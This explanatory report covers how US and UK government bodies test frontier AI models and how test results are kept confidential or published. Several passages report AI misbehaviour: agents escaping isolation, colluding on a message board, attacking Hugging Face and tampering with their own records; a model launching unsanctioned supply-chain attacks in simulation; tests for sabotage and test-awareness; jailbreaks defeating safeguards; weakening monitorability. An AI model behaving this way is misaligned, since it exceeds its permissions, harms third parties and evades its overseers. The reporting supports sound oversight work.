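# Confidentiality and publication of government test results on frontier AI models

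## Who tests AI models for governments, and where the results go

Two government bodies test frontier AI models for dangerous abilities: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The company that builds a model, called the developer, gives officials access under a voluntary testing agreement. Much of the work is pre-deployment testing, which takes place before the developer releases the model. The public sees only part of the results.

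Governments keep private some of their findings about AI models and some of the rules they use for testing. A finding is what a test showed about a particular model, for instance that it could break into a practice computer network, or that a certain style of request got past its refusals. The rules cover how officials choose the models, which abilities worry them, and what thresholds they set. Someone could know all of a scheme's rules without learning any results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not released it in September. That secrecy concerns the rules, and whether anyone outside government will read the test results is a separate question.

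### CAISI

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. It signed its current agreements with developers under that name, but by late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and the head of NIST is also its acting director.

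Its tests concentrate on national security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the 2024 announcement of an interagency group that shares the work, lists cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear security. Some of the test material comes from outside the centre. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for chemical risk, through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

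Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have had partnerships with the centre since 2024 and now work under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that the developers had not released. That total comes from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, in which the agency did not name the models. The centre later stopped publishing reports on how particular models performed, though it still publishes on method. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, it asked for comments on draft guidance. ("SI", for super intelligence, is President Trump's preferred term for AI; uplift is the improvement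 in what people can do when they have a model to help them.)

Besides CAISI, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and made its findings public (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*).

### UK AISI

The British institute was set up in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the Prime Minister broke up the department in July 2026. According to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for the institute moves to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and the cabinet. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that the institute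 had over a hundred technical staff.

The AI Security Institute described what it tests in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024). It tests for misuse, above all help with chemical or biological harm and with cyberattacks. It tests for autonomy, meaning whether a model can carry out long sequences of actions in ways that might escape human oversight. It also tests the safeguards that should stop a model from complying with harmful requests, and it studies effects on society, such as the power to change people's beliefs.

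UK AISI is not a regulator and cannot demand a model, so it has pre-release results to publish or withhold only when a developer chooses to give it access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, stressed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had examined them, according to a *Politico* report cited by Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs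 a Second Act*, write that access returned after 17 days and conclude that the institute can no longer take it for granted.

### From test run to report

UK AISI's 2024 account is the fullest public description, at least for the UK, of what happens to findings from tests done before a model's launch. For example, a developer might give the institute early access to a new model a month before launch, and the model might complete a simulated break-in that no earlier model had managed. Some of the practice may have changed since 2024.

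Because launch dates leave little time, the institute's staff design the experiments in advance, and they write and approve draft reports before they start work on the model. Each draft already includes the background, the method, the scoring rules and the kind of headline claims to expect. The institute compares this to preregistration, the scientific practice of fixing a study's plan before collecting the data.

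Testing then proceeds in three tiers. The first consists of automated question sets and tasks, including "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find an item hidden in a target computer system. These take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying or surprising, staff spend another week or two on manual work. They look for better ways to get the model to show the ability, devise new attacks on the safeguards and read individual successes and failures closely. A large jump in ability, like the one supposed here, calls for a third tier that can last several weeks. It involves expert red teamers, who probe the model for harmful uses, and sometimes a trial that compares people working with and without the model. The three tiers together could easily take longer than the month before launch. A more serious early result therefore makes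 it more likely that the developer will have to decide on release before the testers have finished. As a partial remedy, UK AISI was considering doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar model.

The model under test may also differ from the one the public will use. The AI Security Institute asks for a "helpful only" version, which answers requests that the finished product would refuse, and for a way to switch safeguards off. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or missing safeguards. The model might therefore be capable of the break-in only with its safeguards removed, and a one-sentence summary of the finding could easily leave out that condition.

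The team then completes the internal write-up, which compares the model's score with the performance of people or other leading models. Senior researchers and outside advisers help check its quality, and few others see it at this stage. UK AISI divides its staff into groups with different levels of access, keeps a named list for each group, and uses separate code names for the company and the exercise.

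The developer hears next, in a private report. The institute wants to deliver its results before launch so that the company can strengthen its safeguards against the attacks that succeeded. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests. The developer may not learn everything. The institute wants to share enough for the company to trust and use the results without revealing its own full method, and in 2024 it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that touch on national security. If a public report is expected, the developer may also read a draft and ask for corrections or deletions. The terms of this step, known as developer review, depend on the testing agreement.

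Officials elsewhere in government receive their own briefing. In Britain, the findings inform work with national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). An official abroad may therefore learn of a result that British users of the model never see. Personal links also give ministers more direct access to the findings. Until the end of September 2026, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

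In the United States, security agencies may be involved in testing from the start. The interagency group TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026. The Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and its laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security were among the first. Evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests and give feedback through the group, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. A finding can therefore be recorded first in a classified system, with no earlier open version to release. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

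Publication, if it comes, is the last step.

### The six forms of a result

The same break-in could leave traces in several documents, with different authors and readers.

| Form | Who writes it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Private report to the developer | The testing body | The developer's staff |
| Briefing inside government | The testing body | Ministers, officials, security agencies |
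| Classified assessment | The testing body or a security agency | Officials with clearance and a need to know |
| Paragraph in a system card | The developer | Anyone |
| Named public report | The testing body | Anyone |
| Anonymised or aggregate report | The testing body | Anyone, though readers may be unable to match a result to a model |

A system card is the developer's own report on a model's abilities, risks and tests, usually published at launch. When it includes a government finding, the public reads the developer's description of that finding.

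Some public reports name the models tested. In one, Britain's AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The institute needs no testing agreement for open-weight models because anyone can download their trained parameters.

An anonymised report hides which model produced which result, and an aggregate report pools results from many models. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 is an aggregate report that uses two years of government testing to describe how models' abilities and safeguards have changed.

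Private documents can later become public, as when an official releases a briefing or a minister publishes correspondence. The institute's directors wrote to the Prime Minister on 29 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and Downing Street put the letter online the next day.

### Reasons for secrecy and for publication

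The most obvious reason to keep a result private is commercial. Testers who work on an unreleased model learn what it can do, where it is weak and roughly when it will launch. Developers regard much of this as trade secrets, information that is commercially valuable because competitors do not have it.

Some test details are dangerous in themselves. To show that a safeguard fails, a tester has to find a request that defeats it, and someone with a full record of the test could use it to repeat the attack. UK AISI lists how to misuse systems and remove safeguards as part of the sensitive information its staff handle.

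National security is a related but broader concern. To judge whether a model would help an attacker, officials have to consider specific ways of causing harm, and they may use secret information about who might attempt them. A published assessment could reveal what the security services know, even if all technical instructions were removed.

Testers also have to keep their questions confidential, because a question measures ability only if the answer was not in the model's training data. Questions published online can end up in the data that developers use to train the next model, which may then score well from memory. A developer could also train a model for the test on purpose. UK AISI asks developers to guarantee that they will not log what its testers type, because logs could expose the questions in the same way.

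A testing body without legal powers also depends on developers' goodwill, because it cannot force them to submit their models on time or at all. A company that expects a damaging headline may submit its next model late or withhold it.

The first argument for publication is that it would help the people who use the models. The Associated Press drew a comparison with car safety, where US government researchers crash vehicles, analyse the data and share it with the public. A hospital choosing between two AI models could use test results in much the same way as a car buyer.

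Publishing a test's method and figures also lets outside researchers check the testers' work for errors and interference. The AI Security Institute cautioned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, and considered the science too young for a government test to certify that a model is safe. ABC News reported that some critics fear CAISI's closer ties to the White House could lead officials to alter or tone down findings in deference to the technology companies.

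Lawmakers also need the results. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee holds that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. MPs can hardly judge those decisions without seeing some of the evidence behind them. The British government gave related reasons for its aggregate report in 2025, including public trust and a shared base of evidence for policy.

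## Confidentiality terms and developer review in the testing agreements

Developers and government testers settle many questions about secrecy in the testing agreement, before a test begins. The agreement can cover what the testers must protect, what they may publish, and how much say the company has over a draft. The texts of the American agreements appear to be unpublished, and outsiders know about them from announcements, a slide presentation and a few remarks by officials. The UK institute has described its general policy on publishing results. One of the more detailed accounts of developer review comes from independent researchers outside government, who carried out an investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

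### The American agreements

The first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, are memoranda of understanding, which record how two parties intend to work together, often without legally binding promises. According to NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each one set the framework for the US institute to receive the company's major new models. NIST added that the institute planned to work with its British partners on feedback to the two companies about possible safety improvements. The companies, at least, would therefore learn of the results.

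According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, these agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, but that is not the same as banning publication. The American and British institutes published joint reports on models from both companies in late 2024, so either the agreements allowed some publication or the companies consented to it. Still, nobody seems to have been required to publish a report. The briefing quotes the 2024 announcement on what the agreements contain, and its author may not have seen the memoranda themselves.

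NIST (2026) gave more detail in slides for a March meeting with its outside advisers. According to the slides, CAISI's memoranda provide for access to models before and after release, and for "confidential sharing of evaluation results" to improve safeguards and develop better tests. The memoranda also waive the developers' terms of service, which testers would otherwise violate because the terms normally forbid users to attack a model's safeguards.

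The phrase "confidential sharing" is the closest thing to a published secrecy clause, but it leaves open whether results pass from CAISI to the developer, from the developer to CAISI, or both ways. NIST did not explain whether CAISI could publish a shorter version once the company had read the full one. "Confidential" presumably allows others to see the results, because NIST also told its advisers that the interagency group TRAINS aims to distribute findings to national security agencies. The slide groups the developers' memoranda with those that CAISI has with the UK institute and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, so a given item might not apply to every company.

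NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then, CAISI had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI policy programme of July 2025. It is unclear from the announcement whether the confidentiality terms changed.

NIST said the agreements were meant to share information, help developers make voluntary improvements to their products, and make sure the government understands AI capabilities and international competition. It did not mention informing the public. It also described the agreements as flexible enough to keep up with AI progress. Flexible wording could help testers by letting them add a new kind of test without months of negotiation, but it could also mean that officials and the company have to negotiate the publication of each report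 separately.

The Commerce Department then removed its announcement of the new agreements from its website. On 11 May, six days after its release, the link led to an error message and later to CAISI's own site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The page, which survives in copies, described how the testing works. It never contained test results, though the Reuters headline could suggest that it did.

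The developers may know much more about the government's rules than the public does. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued four federal bodies on 1 September 2026 for documents about the voluntary framework that the White House had finished in August. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government shared the framework and its terms with selected AI companies while neither the public nor Congress had seen them. It also alleges that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement with the government in late June to limit who could receive its most advanced models. Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants, and the process and criteria for deciding who gets access to the models. It did not ask for test results or the classified thresholds.

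Government bodies can choose to publish their memorandums about AI safety work, as the Department of Energy (2024) did with the one it signed with the Commerce Department. An agreement between two parts of government raises fewer worries about trade secrets than one with a developer, which might name an unreleased product or describe how officials will connect to the company's systems. Officials could black out those passages and still publish the clauses on review and publication, which would reveal nothing about a model.

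### The British arrangements

The UK AI Safety Institute's policy on publication dates from February 2024. According to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the institute keeps the details of its methods confidential because someone who knew them might manipulate a test. It aims to publish "a select portion" of its results and restricts proprietary, sensitive and national-security information.

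This gives the institute plenty of discretion. "Sensitive" could cover almost anything awkward, and an aim commits the institute to less than a promise would. The institute did not specify who chooses the portion or what part the developer plays. Readers therefore cannot tell how the unpublished results differ from the published ones.

Some of the methods are public, though. The AI Security Institute writes its tests in Inspect, software it built and released for anyone to use. Outsiders can study how Inspect gives tasks to a model and scores the answers, but they cannot see the tasks the institute reserves for its own tests.

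The institute writes draft reports before testing, which may also affect developer review. If a developer objects to the scoring, staff can reply that they settled it before anyone knew how the model would do. That reply helps less when the objection is about trade secrets. The public could compare the early draft with the final report only if the institute released both.

Sometimes the developer writes the public account. In September 2025, NIST (2025) referred readers to blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic about security improvements that had followed from CAISI's tests. The UK AI Security Institute, which had taken part, pointed to the same posts. According to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the companies had given the testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards. This deeper access probably improves the tests, but it also means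 that the results contain company secrets, which strengthens the companies' claim to decide what can safely be published.

### What a publication clause has to settle

NIST's standard wording for research partnerships is a partial substitute for the missing texts. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST, has a template for cooperative research and development agreements, a common form of contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. CAISI uses contracts of this type with outside researchers, but its agreements with developers are memoranda. The template therefore shows how NIST words confidentiality terms in a related field, but it is not evidence of what OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed.

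The parties first have to define what is confidential. In NCCoE's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement*, "Proprietary Information" means "scientific, business, or financial information", including data created under the agreement. Suppose that CAISI tests a company's unreleased model, and the model completes a simulated break-in in six of ten attempts. Government staff produced that score, but it could still be proprietary if the definition includes data created under the agreement. If the definition includes only what the company supplied, CAISI would have to protect the model and its launch date but could publish the score. Other conditions, such as an exception for information that is already public, might narrow the definition in practice.

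Owning test results is separate from having the right to publish them. A test produces scores, records of everything the model wrote, and sometimes better versions of the test. The government might own all of these but have promised not to publish them, or a company might own the records of what its model wrote but let the testers quote from them. CAISI has evidently thought about this in its dealings with other partners. NIST says one benefit of its research and data agreements with outside evaluators is the ability to share benchmarks that CAISI has improved.

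The clause also needs to set a deadline for developer review and state what happens if the company misses it. Without a deadline, the company can block a report by not replying. If the company has 30 days to read a draft and testing ends a week before launch, the report could come out more than three weeks after the public starts to use the model. The official descriptions of the American and British arrangements give no deadline for this review.

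During that time, the developer's power over the report could range from commenting on it to blocking it. With a right to comment, the developer can argue that the six successes depended on an unrealistic network, and the testers can disagree. With a right to correct facts, it can insist that the report name the right version of the model. A right to delete confidential information can be narrow or broad, depending on how the agreement defines "confidential". If the definition covers every test result, this right amounts to a veto, even if the agreement never uses that word.

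If the testing body and the company disagree about a passage, someone has to decide. This could be the head of the testing body, a lawyer elsewhere in government, or an outside arbitrator whom both sides trust. If the agreement doesn't specify who decides and the testers have promised confidentiality, a cautious official will leave the disputed passage out. Even a testing body with the final say may hesitate to overrule the company, because the company can withhold its next model, so the outcome may depend less on the formal rule than on which side has more to lose from a dispute.

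The parties also have to decide how long secrecy lasts. It could end on a fixed date or at an event such as the model's launch, or it could continue indefinitely. US law on cooperative research agreements lets an agency keep some of the data created under them confidential for up to five years. In AI, that is long enough for a test result to lose nearly all its practical value to the model's users.

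Finally, the clause may restrict what the developer can say about the government. NIST does this in its AI Consortium, a group of more than 290 organisations that work with it on measuring AI. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the amended agreement limits members' public statements about the consortium to a set paragraph, which includes a statement that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product. Members must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance, and they may repost news about NIST's AI work only if NIST published it first.

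These rules stop a company from presenting its contact with the government as a government endorsement. The danger is greater with a testing agreement, because the government has actually evaluated the product. A developer could quote a favourable sentence from a private report in its system card and leave out the unfavourable one beside it. If the testers may not publish anything, they cannot correct the impression. One remedy would be to let the testers publish the rest of any finding that the developer quotes in part.

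### What editors remove from a report

The sections of a draft may contain several kinds of information that someone wants to keep private. Each kind needs different redactions, and the reasons for secrecy can end at different times.

| Type of information | What an editor might remove | What could stay in the report | When the reason for secrecy might end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Details of the model's design, training or unreleased features | The score and the version tested | When the company makes the details public |
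| Attack methods | The exact request or code that defeated a safeguard | The kind of weakness, how often the attack worked, and whether the company fixed it | When developers have fixed the weakness in every model that shares it |
| Test questions | The tasks and their answers | The skill tested, the number of tasks and the scoring rules | When the testers retire the tasks |
| Security information | Intelligence about likely attackers, or technical steps towards a weapon | A general conclusion about the risk, if it does not expose a source | When officials declassify it, which may be never |

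The types overlap, since a description of how a safeguard works can be both a trade secret and a guide to defeating it. This gives a developer some room to choose which argument to make for removing text. A company that would be embarrassed by a successful attack could ask the testers to remove the whole passage for safety reasons, when removing the attacker's exact words would be enough.

A small cut can change what a finding means. Suppose the draft includes the sentence "The model completed the break-in in six of ten attempts with its safeguards off." If an editor removes the words about safeguards, the public version of the model looks more dangerous than the test showed. If the editor removes the numbers, readers can't tell a reliable ability from a lucky run. If the editor removes the whole sentence, the public may read only a reassuring paragraph about some other test.

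Testers could also reduce the problem by learning fewer secrets. CAISI is studying this with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on information held by different organisations. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, they are researching how to evaluate AI rigorously when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential. With such methods, a company might not have to show the testers how its model works, and the testers might not have to show the company their questions. The report would then contain fewer of either party's secrets. But it could still contain a damaging score, and the agreement would still have to specify who may publish that score.

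### The terms of an independent investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got around the measures meant to isolate them from one another. Around 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI allowed three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, to investigate on its premises for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the researchers' findings and the main terms of their access.

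OpenAI agreed at the start that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report. This power was very broad, because almost everything in a company's internal records is non-public, and the researchers could not overrule a cut. To alert readers, they worked out wording with OpenAI to mark where it had removed something. They also stated at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe. In the published version, they wrote that it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

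The marked cuts mostly concern intellectual property. OpenAI withheld some figures, part of one agent's name, and "some context about how this model was trained and used". It also limited quotations from the agents' reasoning, the text a model produces as it works through a task. The researchers' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts, and the company allowed 30 in the public report. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased others in curly brackets, so readers can see where the original words are missing but have to trust the researchers' interpretation. The researchers were sometimes unsure what part of an excerpt meant, and they marked that too.

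The marks show readers where cuts were made and do OpenAI little harm. For instance, a reader who learns that the company removed details of a model's training can ask about them. The statement at the top helps mainly in worse cases, where even describing the missing passage would be contentious. It depends on what the researchers consider important, so it does not rule out smaller unmarked cuts. The official descriptions of CAISI's agreements include no comparable account of who may cut what, or of whether readers will be told.

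Limits on scope can keep more out of a report than redaction does. OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the researchers on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The researchers did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI said in a presentation that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. Both matters fell outside the agreed scope, so the researchers did not investigate them and had no findings on them to redact.

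A government testing agreement might likewise allow officials to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks but not whether it can deceive people. The resulting report could be published without redactions and still omit the most worrying ability, so readers need to know what the testers agreed not to examine as well as what someone removed from their draft.

### Arguments about developer review

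The simplest argument for developer review is that the company knows its model better than the testers do. The testers may have used a faulty setting, run an outdated version or misunderstood a safeguard. They work fast before a launch, and the UK AI Safety Institute gives developers its feedback without any guarantee of accuracy. A developer who reads the draft can catch errors before publication.

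The investigation at OpenAI shows that an exchange over drafts can also produce better evidence. The researchers planned to spend two days there and at first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their early reports, they questioned how OpenAI had put the data together and noted that it was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. Wijk and colleagues estimated that this gave them a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board during the main period. If they had published straight after the first visit, without showing OpenAI a draft, the report would have come out sooner but with less evidence.

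Review also prevents leaks that outsiders could not recognise. A competitor might use a number that looks harmless to a government scientist to work out how large a model is or how much computing power a task used. The company can spot such a number because it knows these details, which the testers can only guess. If the draft describes a working attack, the company can ask for a short delay while it repairs the safeguard. Developers who expect this courtesy may be more willing to share unreleased models.

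The argument against developer review is that it lets a company influence the report on its own model. Even honest corrections can bias the report, because the company has a strong reason to point out errors that make its model look dangerous and much less reason to point out errors that make it look safe. Suppose a draft contains four errors of each kind. If the developer flags only those that make the model look dangerous, every correction is justified, but the finished report is still more favourable than it should be. The testers can counter this only by checking the favourable results as carefully as the developer checks the unfavourable ones.

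Changes of tone are harder to police than deletions because no bracket marks them. After feedback from OpenAI, the investigators made corrections and also edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of these edits may well have improved it. But moving a troubling result from the first page to the tenth changes what most people will learn from a report, even if all the facts remain true.

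The testers may also soften a report without any request from the company. Wijk and colleagues were unusually open about this. They wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they were aware of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators in future. These concerns affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive claims. Their standard policy was to take no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of its models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. CAISI and UK AISI do not need a company's money either, but they have the same reason for tact because they need access to its next model.

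Most of these objections concern the developer's power over a report, and only a few concern its seeing the draft at all. A company could correct facts and propose specific deletions, with a reason for each, while the testers kept control of the conclusions and their order. The testers could then publish a note on what the company had requested and what they had changed. This would preserve most of the accuracy and security benefits of developer review, but no voluntary agreement could protect the testers from a developer that stops cooperating.

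A developer with a broad right of deletion may still allow a damaging report to be published. OpenAI could have removed any non-public information, but the public still learned that hundreds of its agents had joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face, and that some had tampered with their own records. People would have noticed if OpenAI had cut the central findings, because Hugging Face also knew about the attack and OpenAI had already given a public presentation about the incident. When government staff test an unreleased model, outsiders may not even know that the test took place, so a company with the same right of deletion would be under far less pressure to leave a damaging passage in the report.

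## Government results released around a model's launch

The public can learn how a named model did in a government test from either the testing body's own report or the developer's system card.

The testing body chooses the wording and date of its own report, subject to the testing agreement and any developer review. It can state the test conditions and include results that the company would rather leave out. A passage in the system card can reach the model's first users, but the developer decides which government findings to mention and how to describe them, and it can change the text later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and by 11 June the company had added a list of corrections, including to several figures that had the wrong model's name on them. These changes were harmless and Anthropic listed them openly, but no outside body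 had to approve them.

### The joint reports of 2024

In late 2024, the American and British institutes published joint reports on OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (The American institute, then called US AISI, is now CAISI.) Each report consisted of a short web summary and a long technical document.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes ran separate tests and compared the model with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. A month later, their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covered the same areas except safeguards. The institutes added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison models.

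| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" hacking tasks | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: improving other AI models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 American hacking challenges, and the best comparison model solved 14. The institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. They concluded that o1 was roughly level with the other models, except that it solved three cryptography challenges that none of the others could.

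The scores also can't be compared from one report to the next. In November, the upgraded Sonnet averaged 57% at improving other AI models. In December, the best comparison model averaged 49%, even though the comparison models included the upgraded Sonnet. The institutes may have changed the test, or they may have left Sonnet out of that comparison.

The most worrying results concerned Sonnet's safeguards. Both institutes tested them with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. US AISI used public jailbreaks and got past the safeguards in most cases. UK AISI used both public jailbreaks and some of its own, and routinely got past the safeguards. Both institutes wrote that their results matched earlier research on other AI systems.

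In the full report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or suitable for release. The institutes had tuned their testing software for the two Sonnet models, which made them less likely to underestimate the new one but could exaggerate its lead over OpenAI's models. They had also spent far less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it, so a user with more money might get better results.

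UK AISI did not publish its biology results for either model "at this time", though the institutes did disclose that the results existed. The summaries don't explain why they were withheld. The American biology results came mainly from LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical research. Sonnet did worse than human experts on most kinds of question, but with software tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. LAB-Bench measures skills that any biologist might use. The British tests may have measured more directly whether the model could help someone make a weapon, which would be a good reason to withhold the results.

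The American testers relied heavily on public test sets, which outside researchers can run themselves. UK AISI developed 32 of its 47 hacking tasks privately, which helps keep them out of training data but means outsiders have to trust the institute's scores.

The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied for testing had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, so the testers built simple mechanisms to help it recover from errors. This version also lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public version, according to the full report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). That may be why the tests did not cover safeguards. The institutes said their results did not apply to any other version of o1.

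o1's headline hacking score of 45% counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. On an average single attempt, o1 solved 35%, against 30% for the best comparison model. The ten-attempt rule suits cases where an attacker can check whether an attempt worked and try again. The single-attempt score is a better measure of reliability.

The two versions of the o1 report also give different scores for the British apprentice-level hacking tasks. In the web summary, o1 solved 36%, ten points behind the best comparison model. In the full report, it solved 46%, the same as the best comparison model. The 36% may be left over from the previous month, since it was also Sonnet's score in November.

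### Named British reports since 2025

UK AISI has continued to publish reports on named models. Some cover a single launch, and others include a new model as one case in a wider study.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for sabotage as part of its wider studies. On 26 November 2025, it posted early findings on three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 (*Updates on AISI's work*). In the full paper, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues had the models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use, because a model that can tell the difference may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. That month, UK AISI also reported on an expanded version of these tests, run on pre-release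 versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

UK AISI also published a separate report on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected partners because of its abilities. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model also attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

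The simulated network had no defenders or active security software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. So UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, which involved industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary computer network before reaching those systems, so the testers learned little about whether it could attack them.

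In several incidents, AI models had attacked real outside targets during cyber tests, although they were instructed only to complete the test. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested whether it would do the same. The institute used other language models to simulate the whole setting, so Astra could not reach a real system. UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on. The testers had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that should block such activity, so the result measures what the model attempts when nothing stops it. The public version might be blocked much more often. UK AISI explained this in the text, but the report's title mentions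 only the simulation.

On 2 December 2026, UK AISI published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which used pre-deployment tests to study how easily a monitor can catch an AI agent that misbehaves. The monitor is typically another AI model, which reads the agent's actions and sometimes its reasoning (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of the models tested was a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

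### Government tests in system cards

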